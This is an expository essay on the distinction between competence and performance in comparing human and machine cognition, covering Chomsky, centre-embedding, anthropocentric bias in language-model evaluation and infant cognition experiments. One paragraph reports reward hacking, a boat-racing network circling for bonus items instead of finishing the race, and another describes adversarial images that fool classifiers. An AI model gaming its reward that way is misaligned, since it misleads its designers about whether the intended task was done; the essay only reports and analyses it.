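# Performance and competence in comparing human and machine cognition

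## What performance and competence mean

A student may fail to solve a mathematics problem in her head, then solve it at once when given pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use this case in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* to show how a failure can mislead. An examiner who saw only the first attempt would conclude that she did not know the mathematics. But she failed because she had nowhere to keep the intermediate steps, and the examiner never meant to test whether she could manage without writing them down.

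Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the knowledge or capacity a system has and would show under ideal conditions, from *performance*, what the system does on a given test, measured against a standard of success. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to ask which of the two a result reflects. The same question arises when researchers give people and a machine the same test and the machine fails. The machine may lack the ability, or the wording of the question, the range of permitted answers or the memory available may have kept it from showing an ability it has. In the second case, a better test would reveal the ability.

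### Chomsky's distinction

The terms come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that language in actual situations. He held that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits or distraction. Real speakers abandon sentences, change their plan halfway through and make slips. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". Nobody infers that this person has never learned the past tense of "swim". Other failures come from missing knowledge. An English speaker who knows no Mandarin, for example, cannot follow a Mandarin sentence even with better concentration.

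Slips are the easy case, since the same speaker usually gets the word right. A harder one is centre-embedding, which means placing one clause inside another, as in "the dog the cat chased barked". One level of this causes little trouble. Two levels defeat most readers, as a pair of sentences from Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The language faculty that wasn't*, makes plain:

- The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away.
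- The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away.

The two sentences mean roughly the same thing and use almost the same words. In the first, the reader can finish each clause before starting the next. In the second, the reader meets three animals before any verb and has to remember all three, then match them to the verbs in reverse order: the mouse bit, the cat chased, the dog ran away.

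Chomsky held that sentences of the second kind break no rule of English. He called them grammatical but not acceptable, where "acceptable" means natural and immediately understandable without working the sentence out on paper. Grammaticality belongs to competence and acceptability to performance. He attributed the reader's difficulty to limited memory, because his earlier mathematical work had shown that a device with a fixed amount of memory can process chains like the first sentence at any length, but that nesting like that in the second eventually exceeds the device's memory. This explanation predicts that people will stumble over heavily nested sentences, but not over sentences that are merely long. Without a prediction like this, one could excuse any failure by saying that the person had the knowledge but could not show it.

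Chomsky also distinguished competence from what speakers can report, because they cannot become aware of most of the rules and can be wrong about their own language. He knew of no procedure that measures grammatical knowledge directly, so competence always has to be inferred from some kind of performance. A proposed test must agree with native speakers' judgements in clear cases before anyone can rely on it in unclear ones.

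### A definition that fits machines

The word "knowledge" causes difficulty when the system under test is a computer program, because a critic can object that asking what a machine knows already treats it as a person. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

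Under this definition, the tester must state the standard and say which conditions count as ideal. The choice of conditions depends on the ability being tested, so the tester has to specify that ability first. In a mathematics test, pen and paper seem fair, but an answer sheet does not. A calculator is fair if the test is of setting up an equation, but not if it is of long division.

With either definition, a tester can go wrong in two ways. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate them with two students.

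| Case | Test result | Actual competence | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student cheats | Success | Absent | She has mastered the subject |
| A well-prepared student panics | Failure | Present | She has not mastered the subject |

A program that has memorised a huge table of sums is the machine counterpart of the cheating student. It would pass many arithmetic tests but have no competence at addition, because it could not work out a sum missing from the table. Programs do not panic as the anxious student does, but they too can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

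Psychologists guard against both errors when they test people. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who test language models guard almost exclusively against the first, questioning a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf suspect anthropocentric bias, which means judging a machine by human standards without justifying their use. They grant that the motive is respectable, since many of these researchers want to discourage anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a non-human without enough evidence.

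### The dispute over unlimited human competence

Not all linguists accept the distinction in the form Chomsky gave it. A grammar rule that puts a clause inside a clause can apply any number of times, so the grammar allows sentences with ten or a hundred levels of embedding. Christiansen and Chater point out that nobody could understand such sentences or would ever produce them. The standard answer attributes the unlimited embedding to competence and the limits to performance. Christiansen and Chater belong to the usage-based school, which holds that people learn a language from the particular expressions they meet, and they see no need for an infinite competence to explain finite behaviour.

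In experiments, English speakers read sentences with two levels of centre-embedding aloud with the intonation of a list of random words. They have trouble memorising, paraphrasing and understanding these sentences, and judge them ungrammatical. Training, or hints from the meaning of the words, helps only a little. Researchers have found similar limits in French, German, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean. Chomsky's account predicts this difficulty, so the findings don't count against it.

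Differences between people complicate the view that a fixed biological limit on memory makes centre-embedded sentences hard to understand. Spanish and English readers differ in how hard they find these sentences. People with more education understand complex embedded sentences better, and training improves understanding of sentences with a single embedded clause in adults and in children aged three and four. Christiansen and Chater argue that if a fixed biological limit caused the difficulty, speakers of different languages would need to have different memory limits, which they consider highly unlikely. They conclude that handling embedded clauses is a skill acquired through experience with specific constructions. Their argument works well against a memory limit that is the same for everyone and unaffected by practice. It is weaker if practice makes a familiar construction easier to hold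 in memory, because differences in experience would then produce differences in performance under a single shared limit.

Other critics have measured how deep centre-embedding goes in real texts. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine cases of multiple embedding from seven European languages, including Latin. He found a maximum of three levels in writing and almost no multiple embedding in speech. He found no examples of the construction linguists like to cite, "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt". Levinson (2013), in *Recursion in pragmatics*, reports that thirteen examples had three levels, all from collections of historical texts, and that three spoken examples had two levels.

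Levinson also disputes the memory explanation with evidence from conversation. For example, a customer asks for a beer, the seller asks whether the customer is twenty-one, the customer answers, and the seller then answers the first question. One exchange sits inside another, much as a clause sits inside a clause. Levinson reports such nesting to a depth of at least six. If people can keep that many questions open at once, a short memory looks like a poor explanation for their trouble with two open clauses.

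In a 2014 reply, *Recursive Misrepresentations*, Legate, Pesetsky and Yang, three linguists in Chomsky's tradition, argued that a low count means nothing without an expected count to compare it with. They took their expected count from Markus Bader's study of 92 million German sentences. In German, a relative clause can stay next to its noun, in the middle of the sentence, or move to the end, and a second relative clause inside the first has the same two options. Bader found only 423 sentences with both clauses in the middle, a pattern called double centre-embedding, or about 4.6 per million. But writers chose between the two positions for the inner clause at nearly the same rates wherever the outer clause stood, and double centre-embedding was about as frequent as two independent choices would predict. On this evidence, the two choices together explain why it is rare, without a special ban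 at the second level.

They replied to the argument from conversation with their own example, extending the exchange about the beer with a question about the local drinking age and limiting each answer to yes or no. They found it almost impossible to tell which question each of the last two answers belonged to, but fuller answers removed the difficulty. This suggests that nested conversation may have the same sort of limit as nested clauses, though the evidence is three linguists' impressions of an invented dialogue.

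The reply refutes the inference from "rare" to "impossible" for sentences with two levels, but it does not establish that human competence is unlimited. Counting sentences could hardly establish this, because if every further level multiplies the rarity, sentences with five or six levels will be missing from any collection of texts, whether or not the grammar allows them. Unlimited competence remains an inference from the simplest statement of the rule. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that linguists who reject a wide gap between competence and performance can still accept that some limits on behaviour are separate from knowledge of the language.

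Millière argues that excusing human errors while counting a machine's is inconsistent with both views of the gap between competence and performance in people. If the gap is wide, and researchers therefore disregard human slips, it may be reasonable to disregard some machine errors too. If the gap is narrow, human errors made under matched conditions should count against people.

### Species-fair comparison

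Psychologists have used the distinction productively even though linguists disagree about it. Firestone concedes that its theoretical status is still disputed, but defends it because it has helped researchers study other minds. He cites *Species of Mind*, a 1997 book on animal cognition by Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, for the idea of a "species-fair" comparison, in which neither side's success or failure depends on limits unrelated to the ability tested.

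The study of animals shows why this is needed. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers does not start to speak English, but that may only mean that it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers who wanted to know about its capacity for language had to try signs. Nim, the chimpanzee in Firestone's example, learned some signs but never mastered the grammar of sign language. Because signing removed the obstacle of speech, this failure was stronger evidence about his capacity for language than a failure to speak would have been. Firestone applies the idea to machines in three principles, which amount to giving the machine human limits, giving the person machine limits, and fitting the task to each.

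### The machines

Most of the comparisons involve two kinds of machine. The first is the *image classifier*, a neural network, which is a program that developers train by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. It takes in the pixels of a picture, scores every label on a fixed list, and gives the label with the highest score as its answer. Many classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their lists contain entries as specific as "school bus", "chihuahua" and "crossword puzzle". A person shown an odd pattern can call it grey stripes, or say that it looks a bit like a crossword but isn't one, but a classifier of this type must put one of the listed labels first whatever the picture contains.

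A *language model* is a neural network that predicts text. It handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process, so the same input can lead to different outputs on different runs. The probabilities also give a score to any text that already exists. Treating each word as one token, the probability of a short sentence is a product:

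P(the dog barked) = P(the) × P(dog, after "the") × P(barked, after "the dog")

A researcher can examine a language model by reading what it writes or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences that someone else wrote. The second method has no close equivalent for human subjects.

How a model responds to a *prompt*, the text that a user or researcher supplies, depends on its training. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may write another exam question, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers make an *instruction-tuned model* by training a base model further on requests paired with suitable responses. The resulting model will usually try to answer the question. A base model's failure to answer is therefore very little evidence about whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

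Some models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, much like the student with her pen and paper. Many current systems also act as agents, which can search the web or run code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the surrounding program that builds the prompts, calls the tools and processes the answers. An agent's test score measures the model and harness together. The same model may score differently in a different harness, so a tester who wants to compare two models has to use the same harness for both.

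## Defining the ability and setting the human standard

Before choosing a model or a harness, a tester has to decide which ability to test and what would count as having it. "Understands language" is too vague to test. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) split linguistic competence into formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. They base the split on evidence that the two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) classes syntax and word meaning as formal, and reasoning, world knowledge and social reasoning as functional. Language models have done well on formal tests and often struggled on functional ones, although recent training has markedly improved their reasoning. A tester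 who asks a model what a character in a story knows is testing only functional competence, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model "fails at language" as a whole.

### Construct validity

Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the general ability it is meant to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates this with analogical reasoning in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 conference talk. One common test of analogical reasoning uses strings of letters: if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, matched or beat people on several tests of analogy, including this one.

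Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis then changed the alphabet. They rearranged some of the letters in some problems, replaced letters with symbols such as % and & in others, and told the solver the new order each time. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. If the original puzzles had measured a general ability to see analogies, a new alphabet should have made little difference.

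Webb and colleagues replied that a rearranged alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models did badly unless they could run code. They argued that the new puzzles therefore measured counting as well as analogy. Millière and Rathkopf add that people must also keep track of their place in the new alphabet, but that this may not hold them back, especially when they can look at the alphabet again. Researchers can test whether counting caused the errors, but whether keeping one's place in an unfamiliar sequence is part of analogical reasoning is a matter of how they define the construct.

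A definition can also settle the result in advance. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against asking whether a machine shows "real" or "genuine" learning. One group of critics counted learning as real only if the learner could formally demonstrate what it had learned, as a mathematics student can with a proof. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk. Critics who use words like "genuine" can also tighten the definition each time a machine meets it.

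A demanding definition of an ability is sometimes appropriate, as long as its requirements are explicit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a sense of "moral competence" that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. Someone testing only whether a model can tell acceptable acts from unacceptable ones needs a weaker definition, and should say that they are using one.

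The right definition of an ability depends on the purpose of the comparison. Buckner lists several purposes, including deciding a system's legal or moral status, modelling the human mind and replacing human labour. A model of the human mind ought to make the mistakes people make, but a system that replaces a human worker ideally would not.

### Comparing machines with real people

The human side of the comparison needs as much care. Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for scoring non-humans against an inflated picture of human ability. This bias combines two errors. The first is tying an ability to the way humans show it without a theoretical reason. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier draft by Buckner, calls this semantic anthropocentrism. For example, someone might assume that only animals that navigate by sight can have a mental map, when a bat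 might build one from echoes. The second error is an exaggerated idea of how well people think, taken from introspection and tradition instead of experiments. Buckner finds anthropofabulation in four common criticisms of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

Critics say these networks need too much data. ImageNet holds 14 million labelled images. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on 160,000 human games and then played more than 100 million against itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. People can apparently learn a new handwritten character from a single example.

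Buckner replies that this undercounts human experience. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and recordings from sleeping rats show activity that matches maze routes they have never taken. Buckner estimates that the ten minutes amount to tens of thousands of training examples. The adult who learns a handwritten character after seeing it once has also spent years reading and writing. Buckner's count is rough, because successive views of one toy are nearly alike, and he admits that it is hard to decide which features of human learning to count. He does not recount human experience for Go, where the gap is a factor of about two thousand, so the criticism still holds there. But "one example" does not fairly describe how people learn a new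 character.

Adversarial images, which are made or altered so that a machine misclassifies them, look like better evidence that networks differ from people. In a well-known case, a classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight for people to notice. Buckner relies on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks classified ordinary photographs well. When they removed from the training images the features that made networks vulnerable, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. These features therefore help identify what a photograph shows, even if people cannot see them. The altered picture still shows a panda, so "gibbon" is an error if the task is to name the animal, but a network that makes this error may still have learned something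 real about pandas.

Critics also call networks black boxes because nobody can see the reasons for their decisions. Buckner answers with research on how people explain themselves. In choice-blindness experiments, a participant picks one of several options, then the experimenter distracts them and hands them a different one. Most participants readily justify the choice they never made, often without noticing the swap. Some patients with severed connections between the two halves of the brain also give false explanations. If researchers show the instruction "get up and walk" only to the right half, the patient walks. The left half, which controls most speech, then produces a false reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons, so a machine's failure to give its true reasons does not set it apart from people. Buckner grants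 that there may still be good reasons to demand more of machines.

The last criticism concerns *reward hacking*, in which a program collects the reward its designers set without doing what they wanted. A network that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus items, without finishing the race. Buckner compares it with people playing *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few experience points. Nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game. This is the weakest of his four replies, because those players could presumably also play the game properly, but nothing in the boat example shows that the network could have finished the race.

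Buckner's argument supports the rule that testers should treat a failure as a difference between machines and people only if people, tested on the same thing, do not fail in the same way. He does not claim to have proved that networks think as people do, and he sets aside language, causal reasoning and transfer to very different tasks.

### Two ways to underrate a machine

A tester who has an accurate human score can still misread the machine's score. The primatologist Frans de Waal used the word *anthropodenial* for overlooking or dismissing an animal's ability because it does not look human. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the word to language models. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two kinds of anthropocentric bias, one concerning failures and the other concerning successes.

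They call the first *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that failing a test of an ability always means lacking that ability. They name three things that can make a failure misleading. The most familiar is an auxiliary task demand, such as having to answer a question about grammar when the tester only wants to know whether the model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To count as auxiliary, a demand must lower the score and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. In the dispute over rearranged alphabets, Webb and colleagues hold that counting meets both conditions.

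A model can also fail because its computation is limited. It may get a problem wrong when it must answer at once but solve it after writing out intermediate steps.

The remaining cause is interference between mechanisms inside the network. The evidence comes from networks trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where nine plus five is two. Researchers train a network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. Nanda and colleagues (2022) examined such a network during training. It had memorised the answers to the training sums, and it also developed a circuit, a group of connections working together, that could calculate the answer to any sum. But it still did badly on new sums until a later "cleanup" phase of training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even a fully trained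 network can contain several methods at once, so a cruder one could interfere with a better one. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who struggles on a vocabulary test because words from the other language intrude.

Nanda and colleagues could show that the network had the method because they found the circuit. Without such evidence, a tester could blame any failure on interference. Modular addition is also a very small task, and it is uncertain how often interference explains the errors of a large language model.

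Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is refusing to count a machine's success as competence because it used a method humans don't use. If a network adds numbers in a way no person does but correctly answers sums it was not trained on, they would count this as competence at addition, because they judge competence by whether the method is general.

They consider the objection that human cognition may be the only proper standard, because humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from text that humans produced. They accept human cognition as a starting point. Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they use the human ability as a guide to what to look for, without requiring every feature of it. A definition that required brain tissue, for example, would rule out computers before any experiment.

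### The case for caution

The opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, is at least as easy to make. Mitchell shows photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all apparently smiling. The baby is probably happy, but a monkey makes this expression when it is terrified, and the robot's comes from a program that responds to human faces. She argues that fluent text misleads people in the same way, and causes researchers to assume that an exam written for humans will measure the same thing in a machine.

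Her group's work with ConceptARC shows how a good score can mislead. Each puzzle gives examples of one coloured grid changing into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases they gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples but missed the concept. Some rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the models' version of the puzzle. Such a rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours, so rejecting it is not mechanistic chauvinism.

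Some shortcuts are cruder. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes evidence that BERT, an early language model, tended to treat one sentence as following from another whenever the first used only words from the second. By this rule, "the lawyer saw the doctor" implies "the doctor saw the lawyer". A model using this shortcut would score well on a test in which most pairs with shared words match in meaning.

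In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the broader charge that researchers commit an *ascription fallacy* when they infer from a machine's humanlike behaviour that it computes as people do. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments and present as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that a system trained to predict human choices will match them whether or not it shares any human mechanism.

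They support this with an experiment on the two-step task. A participant chooses one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then chooses an alien there who may have treasure. The researchers scored each system on how much probability it gave to the choices people made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores about 0.69. Centaur scored 0.51. Five general language models, which had information about the task's rewards but no special training on human choices, scored between 0.54 and 0.58. A psychological model built for the task scored 0.61.

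This experiment is weaker than the argument it supports, which does not depend on the scores. The general models' scores are estimated from repeated answers, while Centaur's comes directly from its probabilities. And when Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's reward information, which a person would not have had before choosing, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing.

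Da Pelo and colleagues also score Centaur on how closely its mechanisms follow theories of human learning. They mark it down because it has no equivalent of the human working memory limit of three or four items. This criticism is fair if Centaur is meant as a theory of the human mind, because such a theory should explain human limits. If the claim were only that Centaur can plan two steps ahead, marking it down for lacking that limit would be mechanistic chauvinism.

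### Whether a language model has a competence at all

Auxiliary oversight is a mistake only if a model can have a competence that its behaviour fails to show. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that language models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, so when they fail, their competence is at fault. A person who misreads a difficult sentence can recover with more time, but for a language model, he writes, "further time and resources are of no use". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, explain that, on this reasoning, a model's design, its settings and the preceding text fix its probabilities for the next word, and the program always computes them. In lecture slides, Katzir (2026) still lists competence and performance as one of two architectural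 considerations about language models.

Katzir is right that more time does not improve a single prediction. But a system that can write out intermediate steps can use more time to succeed at some tasks it would otherwise fail. Whether the distinction between competence and performance applies therefore depends partly on whether the tester is studying one prediction or the whole process of answering.

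Hu and Levy suggest that the distinction applies even without extra steps. A model's competence would lie in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in what it does when prompted. For example, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or can ask the model which word is most likely to come next. To answer the question, the model must also report on language, and it may fail at that even if its probabilities favour "are".

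This proposal suits grammar better than most abilities. Even in grammar, a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are as well as on whether it is correct, so an unusual grammatical sentence may be less probable than a familiar ungrammatical one. This difference between correctness and likelihood is Katzir's other consideration. Researchers reduce the problem by comparing minimal pairs, in which a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence differ in one feature. For planning or social reasoning, it is often unclear which two texts to compare.

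Following He, Nie and colleagues' *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, *XCOMPS* (2025) treats a model's prompted answers as performance, its internal activity as competence, and its probabilities as something in between. To measure internal activity, researchers train a small classifier, or *probe*, to detect information in it. *XCOMPS* describes this as a direct measure of competence, which goes too far. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers can find information in a network that contributes little to what the network does. Information that a model never uses does not help it meet any standard of success, so a positive probe result needs further evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

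### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a framework from Google DeepMind that makes many of these choices explicit. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the framework is meant to show how close a system comes to the full range of human cognitive abilities. It has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
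- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

A tester gives the system several unpublished tasks for each faculty, in varied formats. People then do the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms on each faculty. Using real people's scores as the standard guards against anthropofabulation.

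The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues give the practical reason that real-world tasks draw on knowledge people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. But "human level" then means the level of educated adults, and a system could fall below it while outperforming many people the sample excludes.

The percentages are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may be made up of different people each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be below the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be higher but could still be far below half.

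Burnell and colleagues say they consider what a system can do, not how it does it, which should protect them from mechanistic chauvinism. But their definition of reasoning normally excludes "automatic pattern matching". A tester who applies that exclusion needs evidence of how the system reached its answers, as well as the answers themselves.

They also prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledge that this can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the conditions equal, but the test still measures searching.

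### What to write down before testing

A tester should make these choices in writing before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to decide that counting is part of analogical reasoning when the machine fails at it, and a distraction when people do. For the letter-string puzzles, the record might look like this:

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can infer a rule from one pair of letter strings and apply it to another |
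| Purpose | To find out what the model can do, not to explain how people do it |
| Standard of success | A list of acceptable answers, fixed in advance and the same for people and the model |
| Auxiliary demands | Counting positions in a rearranged alphabet is not part of the ability |
| Conditions | Both sides see the same instructions and examples, can look back at the alphabet and may write notes |
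| Human standard | The measured scores of a described group of adults, including how widely they vary |
| Method | Any method counts if it also works with new alphabets |
| Evidence | Written answers, because the claim is about solving the puzzle |
| Response to failure | If the model fails only with rearranged alphabets, test its counting separately before concluding that it cannot reason by analogy |

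## Hidden demands in a test, as learned from infants and children

With any test, we can ask what it requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Whether counting is part of analogical reasoning is one case of this question. Psychologists who study infants and young children have worked on it for decades, because their subjects follow instructions poorly, speak little or not at all, and have limited control of their hands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish these extra demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums into a story about a shop adds an auxiliary demand, because the child must also understand the story.

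### Piaget's hidden toy

The psychologist Jean Piaget covered attractive toys with a cloth while infants watched. Infants younger than about nine months did not try to lift the cloth, although they could lift a cloth and grasp a toy. Piaget concluded that they lacked *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

Piaget had seen younger infants do things that suggested they had object permanence. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, recount that between four and nine months, infants who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path. If they drop an object they were holding out of view, they stretch out an arm to recapture it. Piaget discounted this behaviour because the infant might only be continuing a movement already under way. An infant who lifts a cloth to find a hidden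 object has to try something new, which is harder to explain without object permanence.

Piaget had a good reason for preferring the search test, but the new action it required was an added demand, because the infant had to move the cloth in order to get the toy. Piaget's work on movement had shown that infants start to combine actions in this way at about nine months, which is also when they start to search. His test therefore could not distinguish an infant who had forgotten that the toy existed from one who could not organise the actions needed to retrieve it.

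The path an infant's hand must take can affect whether the infant retrieves an object. *Inability of five-month-old infants to retrieve a contiguous object*, by Diamond and Lee, describes an earlier experiment by Diamond and Gilbert in which seven-month-olds succeeded when they could reach straight for the object, but failed when they had to reach over the front wall of a box and curve the hand round. Diamond and Lee suspect that motor control also explains similar failures at five months.

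### Looking instead of reaching

Baillargeon and her colleagues wanted a test that required no reaching and that infants could not pass by continuing an earlier movement. They showed 21 infants, aged about five and a half months on average, a wooden screen that swung up from the floor and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They repeated this until the infants had grown bored, usually meaning that their looking time had fallen by half. Then they stood a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events:

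- In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back down.
- In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and carried on through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. When the screen swung back, the box was still there.

The experimenters produced the impossible event with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen that had no box in its way.

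Infants who have forgotten the box should look longer at the 120-degree movement because it is new, while infants who remember the box and know that solid things cannot pass through each other should look longer at the 180-degree movement, even though they had grown bored with it. The infants looked longer at the 180-degree movement, the impossible event, on all three pairs of trials.

Baillargeon and colleagues also considered that infants might prefer to watch a bigger swing. They tested another 22 infants with the box beside the screen, where it did not block the screen's path. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked at it longer on the first pair of trials. The observers who timed the infants' looks could not see the events, and the parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

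Amy Needham and Renée Baillargeon applied the method to gravity in 1993, with infants aged four and a half months. Firestone points out that an infant may keep dropping a favourite toy because of poor motor control rather than ignorance about falling. The infants in the study only had to watch, and they looked longer at objects that floated unsupported than at objects resting on a surface.

*Object Segregation in Infancy* (Needham, Baillargeon and Kaufman, 1997) describes a related experiment that isolates what the infants were responding to. A gloved hand placed a box against a wall and let go. The two events differed only in the height of a platform under the box, which was either tall enough to hold the box up or too short to touch it. Infants of five and a half months, and some a month younger, looked longer when the box stayed up above the short platform.

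Later experiments with boxes and platforms found that this knowledge develops in stages. At three months, infants expect a box to fall if it loses contact with the platform, but they treat any contact as enough support, even contact with the platform's side. Between four and a half and five and a half months, they come to expect the box to stay up only if it is on top. Until about six and a half months, they accept a box with only 15% of its base on the platform. These failures are more informative than those in Piaget's tests, because the infants had passed a nearly identical test. If a four-month-old stares at a floating box but not at one balanced on the platform's edge, poor eyesight or a short attention span is unlikely to explain the difference.

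Looking tests have demands of their own. Bird and Emery (2009), in *Rooks perceive support relations similar to six-month-old babies*, note that infants under six months reacted to impossible support only when they saw the objects move, not when the display was still. A test can also require memory. In experiments summarised in the University of Illinois' *Infants' Understanding of the Physical World*, a cylinder rolled down a ramp and knocked a toy bug along a track. At about six months, infants expected a bigger cylinder to knock the bug further, but only if the small, medium and large cylinders stood side by side. They failed if they saw one cylinder at a time and had to remember the size of the last. By seven and a half months, they passed both versions. Hu and Frank call such a difference between a low-demand and a high-demand test of the same ability a *demand gap*.

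### Two-year-olds who search in the wrong place

Clumsy hands are not the whole explanation for failed searches, because the gap between looking and searching remains once children can use their hands well. Baillargeon's *Infants' understanding of the physical world* describes an experiment in which infants of two and a half months watched a ball roll behind a screen towards a tall box. They looked longer if the ball turned up on the far side of the box. Yet Hood, Carey and Prasada's *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (2000) reports that two-year-olds who saw a toy dropped behind a screen ignored a solid barrier when deciding where to search for it, although children of two and a half years succeeded.

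The two-year-olds tended to search where they had seen the toy earlier in the session. This looks like a failure of *inhibition*, the ability to hold back a habitual or tempting response. So Hood and colleagues ran a version in which the children had no earlier location to return to. Two-year-olds still failed, so returning to an old location cannot be the whole explanation.

The two tests also differ in that a searching child has to predict where the toy will be, while a watching infant only has to react to a visible outcome. Whether this prediction is an auxiliary demand depends on how the ability is defined. If "knowing that solid objects block each other" means being able to use the fact to find things, most two-year-olds do not yet know it. Bird and Emery report the same split in adult rhesus monkeys, which look longer when food seems to have fallen through a shelf but search for it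 in the wrong place. When experimenters keep the action very simple, however, infants' actions match their looking behavior.

### The false-belief test

The same dispute arose over a test of children's understanding of other minds. In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi. In the version given in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is at the playground, she eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The child has to show where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

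The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi does not know that the chocolate has moved. The success rates rose steeply with age:

| Age | Children who chose the blue cupboard |
|---|---|
| 3–4 years | 0% |
| 4–6 years | 57% |
| 6–9 years | 86% |

Wimmer and Perner's result became the basis for a large literature on *theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people and to use them to predict behaviour. Many researchers concluded from the youngest children's failures that these children could not yet represent a belief that differed from their own.

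Children guessing between two cupboards would be right about half the time, so the youngest, who scored zero, were not guessing. They most probably favoured the green cupboard, where the chocolate really was. They may have had no idea that Maxi could be wrong. But a child who understood Maxi's mistake might also have pointed there because she thought the question was where Maxi *should* look, or because she could not hold back what she knew. She also had to follow the story and remember both locations. The score does not show which of these explanations is correct.

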